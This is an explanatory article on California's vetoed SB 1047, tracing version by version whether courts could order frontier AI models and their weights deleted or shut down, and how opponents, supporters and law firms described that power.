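# Did California's SB 1047 let courts order AI models and their weights deleted?

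## What was SB 1047, and what was said about deleting models?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

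While the legislature was considering the bill, opponents warned that it would let courts order a model shut down, or even order the deletion of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does. From February to July, the text listed deletion among the orders a court could make, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Amendments in August removed the reference to deletion and dropped that condition for injunctions, so the bill that reached Governor Newsom neither mentioned deletion nor ruled it out.

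### What the bill required, and of whom

Wiener aimed the bill at catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final ("enrolled") text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined four kinds of "critical harm." The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did the same. The fourth was any other harm of comparable severity.

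The bill's duties applied to "covered models", which in the enrolled version mainly meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Further training someone else's covered model would have created a new covered model only if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing. The bill as introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar threshold and also covered models that could match a model trained with 10^26 operations on standard tests.

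Few companies could reach that size. Wiener said the largest models trained so far had used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The bill would have applied first to models that nobody had yet released.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer would have had to run those tests and keep the results, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state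 Attorney General. The bill also protected employees who reported problems and laid plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the news outlet's record of the bill's versions, shows that the August amendments replaced this with a plain statement of compliance to the Attorney General.

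### Supporters, opponents and votes

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that promote it, not the legislator who introduces it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, and Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed it separately. In the letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, these opponents argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, that federal standards should come first, and that developers could not meet the certification rules. The quoted passages do not discuss deletion.

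Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking log, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists twelve versions of the text: the introduced version, ten amended versions and the enrolled version.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
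|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approves it | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with major amendments | 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly writes amendments into the text | |
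| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Legislature presents it to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Between 15 and 19 August, the committee had approved the amendments, but the printed bill was still the July version. This matters when checking quotations from that week.

Newsom (2024) did not mention deletion or shutdown in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, and wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Senator Wiener's office said that, after the veto, companies building extremely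 powerful AI faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

### What deleting a model would destroy

During an AI model's training, computers process huge amounts of data and keep adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. In a 2023 fact sheet that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

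If a developer erased every copy of a model, it would still have its program code, its data and its staff's knowledge, but it would have to train the model again. For a covered model under the later versions of the bill, the computing for this would almost by definition cost more than $100 million, if prices were similar to those of the first run. The second run would not produce exactly the same model.

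Stopping a model is much milder than deleting it. The company switches off the service but keeps the weights, so the model can be running again soon after a court lifts the order or the company fixes the fault. SB 1047 used "full shutdown" in this sense. The bill's February text defined it as "the cessation of operation" of a covered model, its copies and its derivatives (altered versions, or versions combined with other software) on all computers and storage devices in a person's custody, control or possession. The mention of storage devices is a little odd, since a model stored on a disk is not operating. But the same text listed deletion separately from shutdown, which suggests that the drafters did not think one included the other.

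A deletion order would cover only the copies held by the parties before the court. If a developer had published its weights for anyone to download, erasing its own copy would leave the others intact. An order would therefore be most effective against a company that had kept its weights secret.

### What a lawsuit under the bill could lead to

The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, would have enforced the act mainly through civil lawsuits, which do not carry prison sentences. The February text required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. The enrolled version let the Attorney General choose whether to sue. Under both versions, a judge would decide whether to grant what the Attorney General requested.

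A judge in such a case can order different kinds of remedy. Damages compensate for a loss. A civil penalty is a fine, which under the enrolled version would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund. For a first violation, the California Legislature capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. If the computing power cost $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million.

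An injunction, unlike a penalty, orders a company to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks contempt of court. An order to stop running a model or to delete it would be an injunction. For a rich company, losing the weights could be far worse than a $10 million penalty, because after paying the penalty it would still have a product to sell.

### Three things called a "kill switch"

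Much of the confusion about the bill came from the phrase "kill switch". It appeared within days of the bill's introduction, in the headline of Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a law firm's alert to clients dated 15 February. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff used it twice in April. On the day of the veto, Michigan Public (2024), a radio network, still reported that companies would have had to enable a "kill switch".

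All of them described the developer's duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The developer, not an official, would control the shutdown. It had to write down in its safety protocol the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and the enrolled version required it to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. The wording in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) was more exact: firms would have had to be able to turn off the models they directly control.

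The words about control came out of an argument with open-source developers, who publish their weights. The February definition covered all copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person", without making clear which person. A company cannot shut down a copy on a stranger's machine, so it was unclear whether developers would have to build in some remote control. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stated that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The enrolled version made this explicit for both covered models and derivatives.

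The bill gave a similar duty to operators of computing clusters, the companies that rent out large groups of linked machines. It counted a cluster if it could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to know who the customer was and be able to cut off the machines. The February version required the ability to do this in "an emergency"; the enrolled version dropped that phrase and referred to any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control. Cutting off the machines stops the work on them but does not require anyone to erase the customer's weights.

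The third thing was the power of a court. This was the only part of the bill that let the state force a shutdown on an unwilling developer, and the only part where the word "deletion" ever appeared. It had little to do with the kill switch, since a developer could have kept its shutdown capability ready for years without going to court, and a judge can order a company to erase files whether or not it has a switch. No version of the bill provided for officials to wipe models by remote control, though someone who heard "kill switch" and knew that the bill also mentioned deletion could easily have pictured that.

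### The claim, from careful to sweeping

The claim about deletion came in several strengths, and they need separate verdicts:

- After harm, or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety, a court could order a developer to delete a covered model and its weights.
- A court could order deletion of a covered model because its developer had violated the act, with no mention of harm.
- The bill would put a kill switch into AI models, open ones included, through which the government could turn them off or erase them.
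- The state could delete any model for any violation.

A weaker version of these claims mentions only shutdown. It needs to be checked separately because the bill treated shutdown and deletion as different orders.

Some of the sweeping claims are wrong about every version of the bill. The state could not delete anything on its own authority, because the Attorney General had to persuade a court. "Any model" is also wrong, because the safety duties on developers concerned covered models and their derivatives, and an ordinary start-up's product was neither unless it was built on a covered model. Whether any violation was enough for a deletion order, or only one that had led to harm or imminent danger, depends on the date of the version.

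## What did each version of the bill let a court order?

Section 22606 of the bill set out what the Attorney General could ask a court for. The first nine of the twelve versions listed deletion there, but allowed it only after harm or when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The last three versions did not mention deletion at all.

| Version (2024) | Attorney General | Deletion | Full shutdown | What required harm or imminent danger |
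|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, 20 March, 8 April | Must sue | Named | Named in a separate paragraph | Deletion and other injunctions |
| 16 April (perhaps also 30 April) | May sue | Named | Named in a separate paragraph | Deletion and other injunctions |
| 16 May, 5 June, 20 June (perhaps also 30 April) | May sue | Named, but not for violations before 2026 | Named in a separate paragraph; for violations before 2026, only if the model posed an imminent threat | Deletion and other injunctions |
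| 3 July | May sue | Named | Named beside deletion | Every injunction, including shutdown |
| 19 August, 22 August, enrolled | May sue | Not named | Not named | Civil penalties against developers, but no injunction |

California's official copy of an amended bill shows removed words struck through and new words in italics. Many websites drop this formatting, so the old and new words run together. In the 16 April version, for example, the Attorney General "shall commence may bring" a lawsuit. The 3 July version is the easiest to misread because it contains the whole of the old Section 22606, struck out, followed by the whole of the new one. Without the formatting, a reader finds two deletion clauses with different conditions, though only the second was still part of the bill.

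### February to April: deletion after harm

As introduced, SB 1047 gave courts three kinds of remedy. The first, "preventive relief", covered injunctions, restraining orders and other orders against whoever was responsible for a violation, "including deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". A court could grant this relief only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A separate paragraph allowed other relief the court thought appropriate, such as damages or an order for a full shutdown. The third remedy was a civil penalty, which did not depend on harm.

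A court could therefore order deletion under this section only if a developer had violated the act and either someone had come to harm or the public was in imminent danger. A developer that had followed every rule could not have lost its model this way, however much damage the model did. A court could also order deletion only if the Attorney General sued. The Attorney General could sue without asking for deletion, and a judge could refuse to order it.

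The March amendments kept the deletion clause, and the 8 April version still had the February wording throughout the section. Until then, the Attorney General had to sue if there was "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the act. The 16 April version required the Attorney General to find a violation first, and made suing optional even then. It also added punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim, but left the deletion clause and its condition unchanged.

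### Did a shutdown order need harm too?

The bill's text differs from the legislature's own summaries on this point. The harm condition applied to relief under "this paragraph", meaning the one on injunctions and deletion. The shutdown order was in the next paragraph, alongside damages, with no condition attached. Read literally, the bill let a court shut down a model over a violation that had caused no harm, but not order its weights deleted.

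In April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff told members otherwise, listing deletion, damages and shutdown together and writing that "these remedies are only available" after harm or when there was an imminent risk or threat. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee said the same in June.

The two committees' summaries don't seem to be independent evidence, because the Assembly staff repeated the Senate's paragraph almost word for word. The Assembly staff still described the civil penalty as a share of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, although the amendments of 5 June had changed it to a share of the cost of computing power. They also left out a ban on deletion orders for early violations, which the bill contained by then. The Senate summary also described the Attorney General as authorised to sue, when the text at that time required it.

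Courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a law's wording is unclear, so a developer facing a shutdown order could have cited these analyses. But the phrase "this paragraph" is fairly clear, and the literal reading is probably better. Until July, a shutdown order was easier to get than a deletion order.

A judge would be unlikely to read the catch-all words about other appropriate relief as also allowing deletion without harm, because that reading would leave the harm condition with almost no effect.

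### May and June: no deletion for violations before 2026

By the 5 June version, the drafters had replaced "harm" with "death or bodily harm to another human, harm to property, theft of property". They kept an imminent risk or threat to public safety as the alternative. Most of this list spelled out what "harm" would ordinarily mean, but it excluded looser ideas such as harm to competition or to a company's reputation.

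A more important change was a new subdivision that limited remedies by the date of the violation. For any violation before 1 January 2026, a court could not order deletion or impose a civil penalty, and it could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety. For violations before July 2025, it also could not award damages to the people affected. A California bill signed in September normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so developers would have had a year in which no violation could lead a court to order their weights deleted.

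This delay was added on either 30 April or 16 May. The 5 June version marks its own changes, and the sentence that made the court's powers subject to the delay is unmarked, so the delay must already have been in the text that the Senate passed on 21 May. The 20 June amendments rewrote much of the rest of the bill but did not change the remedies. The wording that the July version strikes out is the same as the 5 June wording.

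The special rule for shutdowns is also relevant to the difference between the text and the committee staff's reading. If a shutdown already required harm or imminent danger, the rule would only have removed past harm as a ground for one until 2026. If a shutdown required neither, the rule would have been a significant limit during the first year. The second explanation seems more natural, but it isn't conclusive.

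### July: one condition for every injunction

On 3 July the Assembly replaced the whole section. The July version let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" (a declaration is a ruling on who is in the right that doesn't order anyone to act). Its examples were "orders to modify, implement a full shutdown, or delete" the covered model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. The harm condition now applied to all of these, which ended the doubt about whether it applied to shutdown. Judges also gained a milder option, because an order to modify a model could require a new safeguard and leave the weights otherwise intact.

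The July version was harsher on timing than the June version because it removed the delay for deletion. Only the civil penalty kept its 2026 start date. A developer that broke the rules in 2025 and whose model then hurt someone could have been ordered to delete its weights without being liable for a fine, an odd and perhaps unintended result.

The July version narrowed what could trigger relief. Earlier versions had allowed relief "in response to" harm, without specifying what had to cause it. The July version required that a covered model "has caused" the death, injury, damage, theft or misappropriation of property, or that it "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Elsewhere, the same version defined critical harm as harm that a model had "caused or enabled". If a criminal had used a model to plan a theft, a defence lawyer could have argued that the model only enabled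 the theft, and that the trigger did not cover this because it omitted "enabled".

The condition also blocked orders that few developers would have feared. A court could not issue any injunction without harm or imminent danger, even one ordering a company to write the safety protocol that the act required. Only the catch-all for other relief might have allowed such an order, and a judge would have had the same reason for caution as before.

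### August: deletion leaves the text

The August amendments cut the list of examples. The amended bill allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", without mentioning modification, shutdown or deletion, and kept the catch-all for other appropriate relief. The enrolled version used the same wording.

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the bill "no longer explicitly calls out full shutdown or deletion as remedies". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and was presenting the amendments as an answer to critics. Even so, Calvin described only the change in wording and did not promise that courts could no longer order either remedy. The July list had begun with the words "including, but not limited to", so removing the two examples did not by itself forbid them. Whether general injunction law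 would still have allowed deletion is a separate question.

At the same time, the harm condition moved from injunctions to civil penalties. Calvin said developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. According to Calvin, dropping the condition for injunctions brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

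The 19 August amendment roughly swapped the conditions for the two remedies. In July, the Attorney General could get a fine without showing harm, but not an injunction. From 19 August, the Attorney General could get an injunction without showing harm, but not a fine. An opponent could fairly complain that the bill no longer made harm a condition of a drastic order, and a supporter could fairly answer that the bill no longer named such an order.

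### How much harm was enough?

The bill used "critical harm" to mean catastrophes, and that term determined what developers had to test for and guard against. Section 22606 did not use the term, and in every version that named deletion, its harm condition set no minimum dollar amount or number of victims.

Suppose a covered model helped a thief steal $5,000, and its developer had separately failed to report a safety incident. Under the June version, the theft could have met the harm condition, and the failure to report would have been the violation. A court could then have ordered deletion, at least for a violation in 2026 or later. The June text did not limit deletion to catastrophes, but it said only that a court "may" award such relief, and it is hard to imagine a judge doing so over $5,000.

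The other route, an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", was open-ended too, because the bill did not define the phrase. Before anyone was hurt, an Attorney General could have argued that an untested model with signs of a dangerous ability met this standard. It is unclear how often that argument would have succeeded.

### Which copies could an order reach?

From February to June, the bill let a court make a deletion order against "the person responsible for a violation". That would usually have been the developer. The February version defined developers broadly, as anyone who created, owned "or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, except end users and companies building applications on someone else's model. From 20 June, the term covered only a person or company that did the initial training or retrained a covered model on a large enough scale. This clearly excluded a business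 that downloaded a model and adjusted it slightly.

The drafters changed the shutdown definition in the same direction. The 5 June version replaced February's vague "person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. This describes an ordinary open release, in which the publisher posts the weights with standard terms and anyone who accepts the terms can download them. The 20 June rewrite replaced this exception with a simpler test, which covered derivatives only if a developer controlled them.

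The July deletion clause also used that test. It applied to "the covered model and any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The last four words could be read as limiting only the derivatives or the covered model too, but the choice would have made little difference. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the clause didn't cover a copy on a stranger's computer unless the developer controlled it. The enrolled version removed the ambiguity in its definition of full shutdown by stating the control requirement for the covered model as well.

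The February definition of full shutdown covered computers and storage under the developer's control, expressly including those that someone else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented cloud servers. A company also could not have protected its weights simply by moving them to a subsidiary, because the versions from February to July required courts to disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to limit its liability unreasonably, if those structures would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties.

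### Two invented cases

Suppose first that a company spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model in 2026, never writes a safety protocol, and puts the model on sale. Nobody comes to harm. (Until 20 June, the bill excused some developers from the protocol if they could show that their model lacked dangerous abilities. Assume that this one could not.)

Under every version from February to 20 June, a court could not have ordered deletion unless the Attorney General convinced it that the model posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It could have imposed a civil penalty, which under the June formula could reach $20 million for a first violation. Read literally, those versions also let it order a full shutdown. Under the July version, the penalty would have been the same, but the court could not have ordered deletion or a shutdown, and probably could not have ordered the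 company to write the protocol.

The case would have been different under the enrolled version. The company would have owed no civil penalty, because its violation had caused no harm. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction, most obviously one requiring the company to write the protocol and perhaps to stop selling the model until it had. The bill's list of remedies would not have supported a request for deletion, but no requirement to show harm would have blocked one.

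Suppose another company publishes the weights of a covered model in 2026 without running the tests the bill required before release. Criminals download the weights, run them on their own machines and use the model to attack a chain of hospitals, which loses $40 million in ruined equipment and stolen funds. That is less than a tenth of the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm from a cyberattack.

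Under the versions from February to 20 June, the harm condition would still have been met, since the February text required only "harm" and the June text included property damage and theft. Skipping the tests was a violation, so a court could have ordered the company to delete the model and its weights. Under the July version, the company could reasonably have argued against such an order that the criminals caused the losses and the model only enabled them. It could also have argued that the criminals used a derivative, while the condition referred to a covered model. The Attorney General might have replied that the model remained an imminent threat because the criminals could strike again.

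That reply would have shown why the remedy was weak, because the criminals would have kept their copies no matter what the company erased. Under the enrolled version, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty if the skipped tests had caused the harm, and an injunction against the company either way.

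## Who made the claim, and was it accurate when they made it?

Only a few statements of the deletion claim are documented, and most were close to the bill's text at the time. The earliest is in a news article of 14 March 2024, and the earliest from an opponent is in a letter that trade associations sent to senators on 26 March. Both made deletion conditional on harm or risk. Less precise accounts came in July from law firms that were explaining the bill rather than campaigning against it.

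Opponents may also have raised deletion in the Assembly hearings, in letters from individual companies or on social media, so these few statements cannot show how widely the claim spread. The opponents whose objections are best documented focused far more on other complaints, especially liability for what users do with a model and the threat of prison for perjury.

### The first five weeks

The policy analyst Dean Ball published a long critique, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, in Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced the bill. Ball quoted the definitions and safety duties at length, including the duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Ball also warned that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Ball did not mention deletion, although it was in the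 February text.

Chamber of Progress (2024) did not make the claim either in its 11 March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The group argued that developers could not vouch for a model's safety before training it, and that the bill favoured existing models over new ones. It complained that developers would have to play games of "what if" under threat of legal action, but did not discuss what a court might order in such a case.

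Three days later, Eric He (2024) wrote in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, an article for the subscription news service Politico Pro, that a court could order a model's deletion if there was harm or an imminent risk. This was accurate because the bill still had its February wording. Others may have noticed the clause earlier, since the bill had been public since 7 February.

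### The coalition's letter of 26 March

CalChamber (2024) wrote to the same committee on behalf of eight business groups, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Ronak Daylami, who signed the letter, had been chief consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee. In the last of five complaints, Daylami wrote that the bill imposed "excessively harsh penalties, including potentially criminal liability and model deletion". Two sentences later, she specified that deletion was possible "in the face of imminent risk or threat to public safety".

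The claim was nearly accurate for the 20 March version of the bill, which was current at the time. Daylami called deletion a civil penalty, but the bill listed it with injunctions, and the label made it sound more like a punishment than a way to stop a danger. Daylami also left out past harm, which was half of the condition for ordering deletion, so the coalition described the power as narrower than it was.

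The letter made the point only briefly. Most of the paragraph was about perjury and fines, and its one remark about cost, that the sum "could amount to many millions", referred to the fines. The coalition made no argument about what else a company would lose if it lost its weights.

CalChamber (2024) repeated the complaint about deletion publicly on 5 April, with the same condition, in a news item about the bill's progress. The item left out the letter's objections on computing clusters. The March text was still the current version of the bill, so the claim was as accurate as it had been in the letter.

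### What senators heard on 2 April

Neither of the two witnesses against the bill mentioned deletion at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Each had only two minutes, so their silence is weak evidence that they did not care about it. Daylami, speaking for CalChamber, talked about vague requirements and liability, and referred senators to the letter for the details. Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress talked about certification and competition.

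The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, said that the committee had received only two letters of opposition, along with "a bazillion phone calls". One of the two letters therefore raised deletion, but two letters are a small sample.

Senators could get this information from Senate Judiciary Committee staff as well as from the opponents. The staff's analysis for the hearing described the available relief as "ranging from a temporary injunction to deletion" and gave the condition.

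Umberg, a lawyer, questioned Wiener closely about enforcement but did not raise deletion. He asked what "reasonable cause" to sue meant, whether a company that was 1 percent responsible could end up paying all of the damages, and why the bill did not provide for punitive damages. Wiener answered the last question by saying that "any appropriate remedy should be allowed", and gave the example of someone who deliberately built a model to shut off the country's water systems. He was talking about punitive damages, but he was hardly playing down what a court could do. Two weeks later, Wiener amended the bill on reasonable cause and punitive damages but did not change the deletion clause.

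### Prison was the penalty critics talked about

In April, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email from Ball as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have vouched for their first computers "with potential jail time on the line". Ball also objected that developers would need a way to shut off a user's access, and that this would make it nearly impossible to publish the weights of the most advanced models. Ball again did not mention deletion.

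The same is true of a Chamber of Progress campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page is undated, but it quotes wording that entered the bill in early June, when the text still named deletion. It has a section on perjury, which it notes can bring up to four years in prison in California. Chamber of Progress could also have quoted court-ordered deletion as a frightening penalty, but it did not.

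Investors also made the prison argument. On 1 July, Wiener replied in an open letter to Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the letter, published by SafeSecureAI (2024), he first corrected Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software, calling it "categorically false". Wiener's argument was stronger, because perjury means swearing to something you know to be untrue, and a developer who made an honest mistake would not have committed it.

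Critics may have preferred to talk about perjury rather than deletion because a founder can imagine going to prison, while a deletion order would have fallen on the company. This is a guess, as none of these critics explained the choice.

It is unclear whether anyone called the deletion clause "draconian". CalChamber used the phrase "excessively harsh" for perjury, deletion and fines together. Ball did not use "draconian" in the February critique or the April email, and Chamber of Progress did not use it in its letter or on its campaign page. Web searches found no opponent who applied it to the bill. Given how many letters and posts opposed SB 1047, somebody may well have done so, but any quotation would need checking for which penalty the speaker meant, since before the August amendments it could easily have been perjury.

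### The loosest versions came from law firms

Law firms write notes on pending bills for companies that may have to comply with them. They have some reason to make a bill sound important, since worried companies hire lawyers, but they gain little by misreporting it. Two firms described the 3 July version, which still included deletion, subject to the harm condition.

On 19 July, Orrick (2024) reported that the bill would empower the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner to seek penalties and damages "and, in special cases, to order the modification, shutdown, or deletion" of models that developers controlled. "In special cases" is a fair, if vague, summary of the harm condition, and Orrick also included the limit to models under the developer's control. But read literally, the sentence means that state officials could issue these orders themselves, which was false of every version of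 the bill. The Attorney General would have had to ask a court. The Labor Commissioner's role concerned whistleblower protections, as Orrick explained a few paragraphs earlier in the note.

The wording was probably just shorthand. A lawyer would assume that an official "orders" a deletion by going to court, but a reader without legal training might not.

Foley, another firm, correctly explained in its article that the Attorney General could bring a civil action in which "the court may award" relief, including orders to modify, shut down or delete a covered model. The article did not mention the harm condition, so a reader would have concluded that a violation was enough for such an order.

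A reader who combined the two mistakes would conclude that officials could delete a model over any violation, which is the most sweeping form of the claim. The claim could have arisen without a campaigner inventing it, but there is no evidence that anyone came to believe it by reading law-firm notes.

Foley's description of the remedies was accurate only for an earlier version of the bill. The firm later added a line at the top of the article about the veto of 29 September, which it attributed to concerns over which models the bill covered. The rest of the article still describes the July version and discusses what would happen "should the bill pass into law". A reader today could easily conclude that Newsom vetoed a bill that explicitly mentioned deletion, but that wording had been removed six weeks before the veto.

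The trade group NetChoice argued that because of the bill's required "kill switches", nobody would develop open-source AI, "as competitors could shut down their work". No version of the bill gave competitors that power. But NetChoice was talking about shutdown, not erasing weights, so this does not count as a false version of the deletion claim.

### Did supporters deny it?

There is no sign that Wiener or a co-sponsor denied the deletion power while it was in the text. They did call the bill mild, and they mostly answered the charges that opponents pressed hardest.

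In mid-July, Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener calling SB 1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor, told the magazine that the group tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". "Light touch" reasonably described the everyday duties, since developers would write their own safety protocols and no agency would have to approve a model before its release. But it greatly understated the strongest remedy, because the bill's text still named deletion at the time.

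Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, defended the enforcement rules more directly. At a town hall meeting covered in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Kagan called the enforcement "extremely light-touch" because the Attorney General had limited staff and would pursue only "extraordinarily important cases". This is a plausible argument that the state would rarely sue. It would not have reassured a company that expected to be sued, and it did not address what a court could do to that company.

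In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the strongest official attempt to correct misconceptions about the bill. They wrote that it had generated "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and tried "to set the record straight". They denied that it created a licensing regime, banned models above a certain size or imposed exorbitant costs on start-ups, and they reassured open-source developers about the kill switch. They did not deny that courts could order deletion. Later in the same document they described the deletion remedy and its condition, so they evidently did not consider the claim about deletion a misconception.

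The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill and was impatient with its critics. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he went through the June amendments clause by clause and blamed "hyperbolic false claims" for some of them. The post covered a change to how the bill calculated fines, which was in the same section as the deletion clause, but did not discuss deletion. He was objecting to claims that the bill would burden academics and small businesses, or force developers to shut down copies they did not control.

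One supporter, Calvin, finally mentioned deletion after the August amendments, noting that it had been removed and so in effect acknowledging that the bill had named it before. Calvin linked the new limit on civil penalties to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", but didn't link the removal of deletion to any particular critic.

Other supporters described the amended bill less exactly. Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that without harm "there's only injunctive relief". This correctly described the amended text, but "only" makes an injunction sound like the lesser remedy, when it could easily be the costlier one.

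Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* on 27 September, two days before the veto. It discussed perjury and the kill switch among the misrepresented provisions, but not deletion. It also described the most important amendment as letting the Attorney General sue only once critical harm was at issue. This understated the state's power, because the new limit applied only to civil penalties and its bar was lower than "critical harm".

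### After the words were gone

From 19 August, anyone who said that the bill named deletion was describing an earlier version. The coalition of trade associations wrote to Assembly members again on 23 August, in a letter that CCIA (2024) published. The coalition acknowledged that recent amendments had "touched on certain concerns", and its examples were perjury and the timing of training, not the removal of deletion. These were only examples, but they suggest that deletion was no longer a prominent concern for the coalition, if it ever had been. Its main complaint was now that liability would stop developers from publishing the weights of large models.

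Newsom's veto message did not mention deletion, so it is not evidence for or against the claim. The argument that followed was about the bill's scope. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi replied that regulating AI by its function would not work, because people can quickly put a capable general model to almost any use, and its developer has little control over that after release.

By 2025, California was debating SB 53, a successor bill that would require a few large developers to publish their safety policies and follow them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* recalled that Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and groups such as Chamber of Progress had complained that SB 1047's liability provisions would stifle small companies and that developers could go to jail for misuse of their products. Transformer called the second complaint misleading. Its account of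 the campaign against SB 1047 did not mention deletion. One article cannot establish how people generally remember the bill, and some 2025 or 2026 account may well repeat the deletion claim. If so, its accuracy will depend on whether the writer says which version of the bill it refers to.

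## Could a court have ordered deletion anyway, and how unusual would that be?

A court probably could have ordered deletion, but such an order would have been very unusual. The enrolled version of the bill gave judges powers broad enough to include it, though general law would have favored a milder remedy in almost every case. US regulators have made companies destroy much smaller models, mostly in settlements and mostly because of how the companies had obtained data. No US court seems to have ordered a company to delete a frontier model because the model was unsafe.

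### What the general words allowed

In FastDemocracy's copy of the enrolled version, neither the item on injunctions nor the catch-all for other relief is conditional. An order to delete files would have been a familiar kind of injunction, even if its effect was drastic. The Attorney General would have relied mainly on the injunction item, because the catch-all adds little to a list that already includes injunctions.

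A developer could have argued against deletion by pointing out that the legislature took the word "delete" out of the bill in August. California courts sometimes treat the removal of a specific provision as a sign that the legislature did not want it. But deletion had been only an example in the July version's open-ended list, and Calvin described the change under the heading "Simplification of injunctive relief", which does not sound like a ban. A judge might still have hesitated to order something the drafters had just removed.

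The bill's safety duties gave the developer a better argument against deletion, because the bill did not forbid having a dangerous model. It banned releasing a model that was too risky but still let the developer use it for training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law, so the drafters expected companies to keep and study models that were too dangerous to release. A company that withdrew such a model and guarded the weights would no longer have been breaking the ban, so an injunction enforcing it would not have needed to require deletion.

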